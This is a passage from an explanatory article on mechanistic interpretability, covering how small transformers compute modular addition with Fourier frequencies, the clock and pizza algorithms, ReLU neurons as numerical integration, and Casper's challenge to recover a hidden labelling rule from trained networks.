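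With a modulus of 113, a single frequency leaves a much smaller gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. That answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, which rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but −0.65 at frequency 52 (the paper prints −0.56). If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 in total and the best wrong answer, off by 16, would score about 2.6.

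### Sorting the neurons

Each neuron's activations over all 12,769 pairs make a 113 by 113 picture, with a along one side and b along the other. The pictures show repeating patterns. The first neuron's, for example, repeats at frequency 42.

To classify the neurons, Balcells subtracts each neuron's average activation and computes its weights on all the building blocks. For each frequency, he adds up the squares of the weights that belong to it. The neuron's frequency is the one with the largest total, and the variance explained is that total divided by the total over all frequencies. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a polynomial at one of the five frequencies, and a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). For a grid of random numbers, any given frequency would explain about 0.06% of the variance on average, since only eight of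 the 12,768 non-constant blocks belong to it.

Balcells counts 44 neurons at frequency 14, 93 at 35, 145 at 41, 87 at 42 and 64 at 52, which leaves 79 below the threshold. The five frequencies, the total of 433 and the count of 44 at frequency 14 all match the paper's, so he was almost certainly examining the same trained network. His notebook therefore confirms the calculation but doesn't add evidence from a second network.

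The algorithm would still work if each frequency were spread over all 512 neurons, because the sums in steps 2 to 4 would come out the same. In this network, features mostly line up with neurons, as the privileged basis would suggest, but with 512 neurons for five frequencies, there was little need for one neuron to represent several.

Neuron B in the XOR network detects "both", but no neuron in this network detects a particular sum or answer. A neuron at frequency 14 contributes one wavy pattern, which is useful only when added to the patterns of the other 43 neurons at that frequency.

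### What the output weights show

The classification uses only activations, so the output weights can serve as a separate check. Each neuron's column in the neuron-logit map has one entry for each of the 113 answers, so it can be Fourier transformed too. Across all the neurons, the map consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five key frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the map's size.

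The map also matches the neuron groups. The columns of the 44 neurons at frequency 14 contain the cosine and sine of that frequency and no other notable component, and the same holds for the other groups at their own frequencies. This agreement is strong evidence for the proposed algorithm because the method does not force it. A neuron that was active in a frequency-14 pattern but wrote a frequency-35 wave to the answers would not fit the algorithm.

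The researchers then checked whether the neurons together compute what step 3 needs. For the cosine at frequency 14, they weighted each neuron's activation by the amount of $\cos(w_{14}c)$ in its output column and added up the results, which gives one number for every pair (a, b). The two largest terms in this function of a and b are $44.6\cos(w_{14}a)\cos(w_{14}b)$ and $-43.6\sin(w_{14}a)\sin(w_{14}b)$. These nearly match the trigonometric identity, which requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. A single term, $44.1\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$, explains 93.2% of the variance. Across the ten such sums, two per frequency, the share ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of research notes on the paper, suggests plotting the values themselves as a more direct check. Pairs with the same sum, such as (8, 0) and (4, 4), should give the same value, so the plot should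 show diagonal stripes.

Individual neurons also contain terms that depend on a alone or b alone, which don't help identify the sum. These terms barely appear in the logits, so they must mostly cancel across neurons. Neurons with different phases could produce this cancellation, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the phases spread out evenly in two-layer networks with many neurons.

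Finally, the researchers fitted all the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. There are about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the sum explains 95% of their variance with five fitted coefficients.

### Putting formulas in place of neurons

A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the fitted part, so Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values of their polynomials and left the other 79 alone. The loss rose by 3%, and the accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the part of each polynomial that has the form $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, the loss fell by 77%.

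| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.41\times10^{-7}$ |
| Polynomials in place of 433 neurons | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ |
| Neurons keep only their sum-of-angles terms | $5.54\times10^{-8}$ |
| Logits keep only the key frequencies | $7.24\times10^{-8}$ |
| Activations keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | $1.19\times10^{-7}$ |
| Activations lose those ten directions | 5.27 |

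Several of these simplifications lower the loss, which suggests that the parts they remove are noise that slightly favours wrong answers. Removing the ten directions, by contrast, makes the network perform worse than guessing.

The percentages need some care, because they refer to a tiny loss. A fall of 77% moves the probability of the right answer from roughly 99.99998% to 99.999994%. The 3% rise also needs a comparison with plain ablation, which Balcells provides. He kept only the key-frequency part of each group's activations, and then removed the groups one at a time:

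| Group removed | Neurons | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0000002 |
| Frequency 14 | 44 | 0.00020 |
| Frequency 35 | 93 | 0.00046 |
| Frequency 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| Frequency 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| Frequency 52 | 64 | 0.024 |
| The remaining neurons | 79 | 0.0000011 |

Removing any one of the five groups raises the loss by a factor of at least a thousand, so a 3% rise means the formulas preserve nearly everything the neurons contribute. Balcells's own version of the substitution lowered the loss by 7%. The two results probably differ because of measurement details, and both changes are negligible compared with the effect of removing a group.

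The network still works without any single group. Even the loss of 0.024 corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right answer. Larger groups aren't always more important, since the largest, at frequency 41, matters much less than the 64 neurons at frequency 52. A rough calculation from the algorithm may explain why frequency 52 matters most. With that frequency removed and the other four waves weighted equally, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 3.2. Removing any other frequency leaves a wider gap. The real weights are unequal, but the calculation still correctly identifies the most important group.

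All these tests treat many neurons at once. The paper doesn't report the effect of replacing or removing a single neuron, which would probably be small because each frequency has dozens of neurons.

Nanda and colleagues trained more networks to test whether the same algorithm would appear again. Four networks that differed from the main one only in their random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, a different set every time. Removing those frequencies from the logits raised the loss above 6, while removing everything else lowered it. Networks with moduli of 53 and 109 gave similar results. In some two-layer networks, the sum-of-angles terms explained less of the variance, as little as 72% on average. In networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the embeddings were no longer confined to a few frequencies. For all these networks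 the paper reports only totals over the neurons, so the finding that 433 of 512 neurons follow one frequency comes from the main network alone.

### The same test in the wrong coordinates

A later study of multiplication shows how much the result depends on choosing suitable waves. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different and less readable algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer of the same design, with 512 neurons, to multiply numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Nguyen tested whether each neuron had more than 85% of its variation at one frequency. None did, and a neuron's best frequency accounted for only 5% of its variation on average.

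Nguyen then relabelled each number from 1 to 112 by its discrete logarithm, the exponent to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so multiplication modulo 113 becomes addition modulo 112. With modulus 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. This matches 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. When Nguyen ordered the rows and columns of each activation picture by exponent, diagonal stripes appeared, and 496 of the 512 neurons passed the test. The embeddings had just four key frequencies. Nguyen concludes that the network runs the addition algorithm on the exponents. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starting weights showed the same mechanism.

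Both analyses used the same network and threshold. Someone who had run only the first might have concluded that the neurons were noise or heavily polysemantic. Here the right order for the numbers is known from mathematics, but nobody has a comparable ordering for most of what a language model processes. A search for single-neuron roles may therefore find nothing because it uses the wrong coordinates, even when the neurons do have such roles.

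### What the paper left open

The largest gap is in step 2. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and cuts off the negative part, and neither operation multiplies $\cos(w_k a)$ by $\cos(w_k b)$. The attention layer can do part of this multiplication, because a head's attention weight and the vector it carries both depend on the input. The heads' attention weights also follow waves, with one head at frequency 35, one at 52, and two at 42. According to the paper, the heads at 35 and 52 mostly carry information at their own frequency, so they produce products at that frequency before the MLP. The two heads at 42 have opposite attention patterns and carry nearly the same information, so their products cancel, and together they only amplify all five frequencies.

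This leaves the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, which the 276 ReLU neurons in those three groups presumably make. The paper shows that the products are present after the ReLU, but not how the ReLU creates them. The training course Balcells worked from gives a rough argument that a ReLU applied to a sum of two cosines behaves approximately as if it contained their product. The course calls the argument "handwavey", and Balcells writes that he didn't fully understand it.

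*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* presses this objection further, arguing that the analysis shows only that a + b exists by the end of the network, which the network's good performance already implied. This is a little harsh, because good performance implies that the neurons carry the information somehow, but not that they carry it at five frequencies, sorted by neuron, in the form the output weights need. The objection is fair, though, about how the network computes the sum. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) likewise says that the ReLU layer remained a black box, and proposes that such layers perform numerical integration. Even the description of the neurons is open to dispute, as *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) models them as one wave in a plus one wave in b, without the products.

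The 79 neurons below the threshold have no assigned role. Balcells found that they seem to be active on every input. A ReLU neuron that is always active passes its input through unchanged, so it can't create products and can only pass on what the attention layer has made. In the version of the network that keeps only the key-frequency parts of the other neurons, removing these 79 raises the loss about sixfold. That increase is too small to affect the answers, but it suggests that these neurons do something.

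Nanda and colleagues are cautious about what their success implies for other networks. The analysis took a great deal of manual work on a small network trained on one task, and they think larger models will need automated methods. They also consider it unclear whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation people could understand. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier version of the work, Nanda said he was proud to have shown that one can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but acknowledged that some details of even this network were not fully understood. He called the techniques "super specific" to modular addition and said that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to analyse. He did hope the techniques would help explain how language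 models add, and researchers have since reported similar waves in those models.

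## Modular addition revisited: how the neurons add up to the answer

Nanda and colleagues left open how ReLU neurons turn waves in a and waves in b into the waves in a + b that the output weights need. Knowing each neuron's frequency doesn't settle this, because all the neurons in a group share the same frequency.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* makes this gap measurable. With only the earlier description, one has to run the layer on every pair of numbers to find out what it does, so that description hasn't compressed anything. For a simplified transformer from an earlier study, the paper gives an explanation that guarantees something about the output after a single pass through the weights.

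### Averaging two points on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and another had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its neurons received only an average of the vectors for a and b. They use the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed, and they attribute its multiplication to the attention layer. That layer cannot multiply when attention is constant, yet the network still learned the task perfectly, using a method they named the "pizza".

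The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two points on the circle. On a clock face, where each number is 30 degrees from the next, 1 and 3 sit at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 60 degrees. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction, but closer to the centre. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, because 16 wraps around to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore fall on one line through the centre, and the region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle merges the two slices. Here, 60 degrees becomes 120, and 240 becomes 480, which is also 120 degrees, the position of the number 4.

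In formulas, with $w = 2\pi k/59$ for frequency $k$, the midpoint has the coordinates

$$\frac{\cos wa+\cos wb}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\qquad \frac{\sin wa+\sin wb}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

The neurons then have to double the angle $w(a+b)/2$. Zhong and colleagues point out that $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ (it is never off by more than 0.17), and two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since $|x|$ is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit for a candidate answer c comes out as

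$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock's logit has only the second factor. The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish the sums 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the two algorithms. Their statistic, distance irrelevance, divides the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b by its variation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the logit and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they cut the constant-attention network's embeddings down to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its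 logits and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The embeddings also contained three circles at twice the frequencies of the main ones, which place numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle next to each other. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%.

They also trained networks that mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share. However, this comparison covers only networks with clean circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had embeddings in the shape of a line or a more complicated curve, and they did not work out how those networks add.

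### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Constant attention makes the neurons' inputs simple. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and the same wave in b, with the same frequency w and phase φ. By the midpoint formula, this sum equals $\cos(w(a-b)/2)\cos(s+\varphi)$ up to a constant factor, where $s=w(a+b)/2$. The first cosine is the same for all neurons at that frequency, so they differ only in φ. *Modular addition without black-boxes* studied one such network with 512 neurons in detail. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the input and more than 98% in the output weights.

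The frequencies alone would not have been enough, but the phases also follow a rule. A neuron's output weights form a wave over the candidate answers, $\cos(wc+\psi)$, and the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. Ignoring the sign of the first factor, the neuron is most active when $s=-\varphi$, that is, when the summed angle is −2φ. Its output wave peaks at the answer with the same angle, so each neuron gives the most support to the sum that activates it most.

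A single neuron is a very blunt instrument, though, because it is active over half the circle. The answer comes from adding up all the neurons at one frequency. The researchers treat this sum as an estimate of an area. Each neuron is a rectangle that stands at position φ. Its height is the activation times the output weight for c, and its width is the share of the circle that the neuron covers. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become the integral

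$$I=\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}[\cos(s+\varphi)]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

This integral has a simple value, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Substitute $\theta=s+\varphi$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta+wc-2s)$. Everything repeats after a full turn, so the limits can stay at −π and π.
2. The ReLU is zero wherever $\cos\theta$ is negative, which leaves only θ between −π/2 and π/2.
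3. Split the second factor into $\cos(wc-2s)\cos 2\theta-\sin(wc-2s)\sin 2\theta$. The sine part cancels, because its values at θ and −θ are opposite.
4. What remains is $\cos(wc-2s)$ times the integral of $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta$ from −π/2 to π/2. Since $\cos\theta\cos2\theta=\frac12(\cos\theta+\cos3\theta)$, that integral is $\frac12(2-\frac23)=\frac23$.

So $I=\frac23\cos(wc-2s)=\frac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is the wave the output weights were expected to need. Each neuron cuts off the negative half of a wave, and adding up the results at many phases gives the product, so no neuron has to multiply. If the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ is negative, the neurons on the other half of the circle are active instead, but the result is the same because moving φ by half a turn moves 2φ by a full turn.

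The simplest case to check by hand is s = 0 and c = 0, where the true value is 2/3. With 16 evenly spaced neurons, the heights are:

| Phase φ | Neurons | Activation | Output weight | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ±22.5° | 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ±45° | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| ±67.5° | 2 | 0.38 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| ±90° and beyond | 9 | 0 | varies | 0 |

With 16 neurons, the rectangle heights add up to 1.765 and each rectangle is 2π/16 = 0.393 wide, so the estimate of the integral is 0.693, compared with a true value of 0.667. With eight neurons, only the one at phase 0 contributes, and the estimate is 0.785. With 32, it is 0.673. The score also depends on the input when there are too few neurons. With eight, the right answer scores 0.785 when half the summed angle lines up with one of the phases, but only 0.601 when it falls midway between two.

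### How well the integral describes real networks

The trained network's phases are less regular than in this example. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, roughly what about 116 points placed at random on the circle would give. The approximation is still good. When the researchers ran the network on all inputs, its sums differed from the integral by 3% to 5% at its four key frequencies.

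They then derived a limit on the error from the weights alone. The curve is never steeper than 2, so the error of a rectangle of known width and position is limited, whatever a, b and c are. Adding up these limits, plus a small allowance for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives a total limit of 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. Anything below 100% is better than assuming the layer outputs zero, so the explanation does save work. But the total limit is more than ten times the actual error, and the researchers say they don't know how to account for neighbouring errors that cancel.

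These percentages also apply only to part of the ReLU. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the ceiling applies to the |x|/2 part because the x/2 part integrates to zero. For the whole ReLU, the tightest ceilings ranged from 0.34 to 0.55, while the integral's average size was 0.42. At frequency 12, the ceiling is 0.55, so it guarantees no better accuracy than assuming the integral is zero. The evidence that this network approximates the integral comes mainly from running it.

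The researchers trained another 150 networks from different random starts, for 151 in all. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions. Among the 100, the doubled phase held well at every key frequency in 78, and the phases passed a lenient test of even spacing in 54. The error was below 10% in 82% of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. Networks of this design therefore usually use numerical integration, though the evidence is weaker for the third of the networks that the error check left out.

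The main network has constant attention, so it should use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in its logits and the pizza formula only 86%. The mismatch comes from a small second wave in each neuron, at twice its main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is −1, so the term raises the correct answer's logit exactly where the main wave contributes nothing. For most neurons, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the input's variance, and the second wave is in the remainder. So logits that fit the clock formula don't prove that a network uses the clock algorithm.

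### Two formulas for the same neuron

The integral assumes that a neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Nanda and colleagues instead described their neurons with polynomials that also contain products of the two waves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) support the simpler formula. They trained transformers and plain MLP networks with one to four layers, over a wide range of training settings. In the first layer of every design, one wave in a plus one in b fitted the neurons very well. When they replaced the neurons in all layers of the plain MLP networks with sums of such waves, accuracy usually stayed at 100%. Fitting the neurons in later layers of transformers also required terms in a + b.

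Much of this disagreement disappears once one notices that the formulas describe different quantities. McCracken and colleagues fit a neuron's input, before the ReLU, and Nanda and colleagues fit its output, after the ReLU. For an idealised neuron with equal waves in a and b and no bias, one can work out how the two are related. Writing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two angles,

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)\approx 0.41+0.5\cos\alpha+0.5\cos\beta+0.54\cos\alpha\cos\beta$$

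These terms capture 96% of the output's variance, so a neuron that fits the simpler formula perfectly would also pass Nanda and colleagues' test, which required 85%. The last term is the product that the "handwavey" argument in Balcells's training course relied on, so the argument was sound. How much multiplication happens before the neurons, in the attention layer, is still disputed.

McCracken and colleagues also propose a more general description. On a circle for modulus 7 at frequency 2, the numbers run in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and a neuron whose input wave peaks at 0 is active for 3, 0 and 4. They call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. In an exact coset, all the numbers leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, for example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13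 is 10. They argue that networks combine overlapping runs in a similar way, where each frequency narrows down the answer and only the right one fits them all. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the others by a clear margin, and the number of frequencies in their networks grew at about that rate. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

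Nearly any network whose neurons respond to waves at several frequencies would fit this description. The formula for the neurons' inputs is more informative because it could easily have been wrong.

### Does any network use the clock?

If first-layer neurons read only separate waves in a and b, then the attention layer hasn't multiplied anything, and the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it shouldn't exist. Some of the same researchers, with others, argue this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, MLP networks that receive the sum of the vectors for a and b, and MLP networks that receive the two vectors side by side.

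The researchers looked at the inputs to all neurons of one frequency together. If each neuron has the same phase for a as for b, all these inputs are mixtures of just two quantities, $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. Plotted for every pair (a, b), these quantities fill a disc, as the midpoints do in the pizza. If the two phases are independent, the inputs need four quantities, and the pairs form the surface of a doughnut, or torus. The clock would produce an empty circle. The clock network and the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published both had discs, and these were nearly identical. In their own networks, the researchers recorded the pair that activates each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, a is close to b in this pair, as it usually was in both kinds of transformer. By their measure, the two kinds were at least five times closer to each other than to the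 MLP networks that receive the vectors side by side.

The downloaded networks are the best evidence that the clock does not occur, because one of them was supposed to be a clock. The researchers' theorem that the clock cannot occur adds less, because it assumes that every neuron receives one wave in a and one in b. A clock's neurons would receive products, so the assumption already excludes the clock. The researchers also assumed this formula when they read the phases off the 703 networks. They report that some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention transformers contain a term in a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Their conclusion that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" therefore holds for whole networks, but some multiplication occurs before the MLP. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two attention heads appeared to produce products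 at frequencies 35 and 52, and the later work does not contradict this.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks with many different learning rules and found a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, higher than that of the original clock. They conclude that none of these networks uses the pizza, which seems right. This seems at first to contradict the earlier findings, but these networks have no attention layer and two hidden layers, work with modulus 31, and have separate input weights for a and b, much like the side-by-side design.

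| Network | What the neurons read | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention, modulus 59 (Zhong and colleagues) | Average of the two vectors | 0.17 |
| Learned attention, modulus 59 (Zhong and colleagues) | Attention-weighted sum of the two vectors | 0.85 |
| No attention, modulus 31 (Sager and colleagues) | Each number through its own weights | 0.976 to 0.990 |

The side-by-side networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* also scored high on distance irrelevance, and they formed a torus. Because a and b have separate phases, for every difference a − b some neurons respond strongly, so the pizza's weak spot never arises. A high score therefore rules out a pizza but doesn't show that there is a clock. In the November study, the clock formula explained 42% to 68% of the variance in the logits for all but one of the learning rules, and 90% for the remaining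 one. Adding the pizza's terms barely raised these figures, so much of the variance fits neither formula. For the two networks that Sager and colleagues checked most closely, the fitted formula alone still classified every unseen pair correctly.

### Why a neuron ends up with one frequency

None of this explains why a neuron settles on a single frequency during training, or why its output phase is double its input phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* derives both from the training process. It studies a network with 512 neurons and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Most of the analysis uses training on all input pairs, with none held out.

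Each neuron starts with random weights, which are a mixture of all 11 frequencies for this modulus. Each frequency has a size and a phase in the input weights and another size and phase in the output weights. Its mismatch is twice the input phase minus the output phase. When the starting weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron hardly affect one another early in training. Each frequency's phases rotate until the mismatch is gone, while its size grows at a rate that depends on the cosine of the mismatch. Well-aligned frequencies therefore grow fastest, and growth speeds up as a frequency gets larger. A frequency that starts large and nearly aligned soon outgrows the others, and the neuron's final weights follow that frequency alone. The researchers call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency wins. Their main proof covers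 a network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, but networks trained with ReLU ended up with the same pattern.

This also suggests an explanation for grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen pairs. When the researchers held back a quarter of the pairs, the frequencies in each neuron grew at different speeds, and the network fitted the training pairs with a mixture of them. At that stage, it was right only on the training pairs and their mirror images (b + a for a + b). Weight decay, a penalty that constantly shrinks the weights, then removed the losing frequencies, and the error on unseen pairs dropped.

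### How the neurons cancel each other's errors

With squaring instead of a ReLU, one can write down exactly what a single neuron contributes to the logit for answer c. Up to a constant, it is

$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c))+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's own phase and are together up to three times as large, so a single neuron is a poor guide. But the first term is the same for every neuron at that frequency, while the other two average out to zero if the phases are spread evenly. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough. For a = b = 0, where the right answer is 0, they contribute:

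| Phase | Right answer | Answer half a turn away |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | −4 |
| 60° | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3 | −3 |

The researchers describe this as majority voting, which is a little misleading because two of the three neurons in the example favour the wrong answer. The sum is right because the third is eight times as strong on this pair. The mechanism is closer to an average in which errors cancel. The example also shows why describing neurons one at a time would not have revealed the algorithm, since the neuron at 60° favours the wrong answer on this input but the network still needs it.

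If all frequencies are equally strong and the phases are balanced, then with modulus 23 and in suitable units, the right answer has a logit of 10.5 and nearly every wrong answer has a logit of −1. The exceptions are 2a and 2b, which score 4.75 because of the $\cos^2$ factor. For 3 + 5, the right answer, 8, is well ahead, but 6 and 10 score higher than the other wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five frequencies, so its logits don't take this exact form, but the cancellation within each frequency does not depend on how many frequencies there are. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer use all frequencies when each number has its own separate input, while networks with learned embeddings or more layers use only a few. They don't know why.

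*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports an experiment that supports the idea that the ReLU's exact shape hardly matters. The researchers trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power and the exponential function. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. Of the functions tested, only the two that failed satisfy f(−x) = −f(x). This agrees with the integral account, in which the x/2 part of the ReLU cancels and only the |x|/2 part contributes to the answer.

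The number of neurons that take part in the cancellation depends partly on the training method. In the networks of Sager and colleagues, ordinary training left about 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons nearly unused. When they rescaled the training signal to the same size for every neuron, the effective number of neurons, measured by how evenly the output weights are distributed, rose from 154 to 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, and by their checks the algorithm stayed the same. A neuron that is nearly unused in one network may have a clear role in another that uses the same algorithm.

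### Other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, but the order in which one combines them matters. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn all such tasks by turning the elements into matrices and multiplying them, with the circle algorithm as the special case for modular addition. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on exact cosets instead. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that for every finite group, each neuron's weights almost surely converge to a single irreducible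 representation, which is a way of writing the group's elements as matrices that one cannot break down into smaller ones. For modular addition, these representations are the frequencies. The proof assumes a two-layer network that squares its inputs and sees every combination during training. For groups in which the order doesn't matter, they also show that the neurons' errors cancel as they do in modular addition. For the other groups, they don't establish how the neurons together arrive at the answer, so the disagreement over rearrangements remains open.

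## A hidden labelling rule: the answer lay in the embeddings, not in single neurons

The researchers who explained modular addition chose the task themselves and already knew its rule. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small networks trained on labels from secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he worried the field owed much of its progress to hand-picked models and tasks. By contrast, entrants in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that ran into 2026, knew the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list, and looked only for the algorithm.

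Casper's first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. The labelling rule gave 1 to images that were very similar or very dissimilar to one particular picture, and 0 to those in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors for this picture and for its opposite. Casper called their result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, though he had published the picture as a hint and later regretted doing so.

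The second network was a one-layer transformer much like the one for modular addition, but with twice as many attention heads (eight) and neurons (1,024). It reads two numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, then a fixed token, at which it outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

### The secret rule

The rule starts with a score of 0 and changes it in four steps:

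1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If the score is now below −3 and $y < 133 - x$, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. These are the labels for five values of x:

| x | Step 3 adds | Values of y with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −5 | 2 to 48 |
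| 39 | −2 | 0 to 57 and 62 to 112 |
| 40 | −1 | 65 to 112 |
| 41 | 1 | 62 to 112 |
| 111 | −4 | none |

Step 3 depends only on x, and its result changes irregularly from one x to the next. On a grid with a row for each x and a column for each y, the labels therefore form irregular horizontal bars, and the other steps make the ends of the bars slanted or curved. About 43% of the pairs have label 1, so always answering 0 would be right about 57% of the time.

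Even with a complete list of labels, one could at best find a rule that gives the same labels, not identify this exact rule. Before step 4 the score is always a whole number, so replacing 5.5 with any number from 5 up to, but not including, 6 would leave every label unchanged.

### Two thresholds before the MLP

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the answer for the transformer in the vector at the third position, after the attention layer and before the MLP. They had first studied the attention patterns, swapped attention outputs between inputs and ablated MLP neurons, but none of this led them to the solution. They spent about 24 working hours on each network. Heimersheim published the transformer solution as StefanHex in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (May 2023).

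The third token is always the same, so any information about x and y in the vector at that position must have come through the attention layer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed every head's attention weights at their averages over all inputs, and the network still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly. It made about 930 mistakes instead of 180, but it became much simpler to analyse. With the weights fixed, each value of x adds one fixed vector, each value of y adds another, and the vector at the third position is their sum plus a constant. They call these fixed contributions extended embeddings.

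They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the vectors along the top two directions, the classes were already almost separate, and two straight lines marked the border. A pair had label 1 if it lay on the right side of both lines. With fixed attention, this becomes

$$a(x)+b(y)>s\quad\text{and}\quad c(x)+d(y)>t$$

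where a, b, c and d are lists with one number per token, and s and t are thresholds. Drawing the two lines on the plots reproduced 97.4% of the full network's own labels and 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's. The conditions computed from the four lists agreed with the full network less often, on 91.5% of pairs, because they ignore how its attention varies.

They found no equation in the lists, although one rises roughly with y. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in compressed form, using four lists of 114 numbers (one for each token) instead of thousands of labels.

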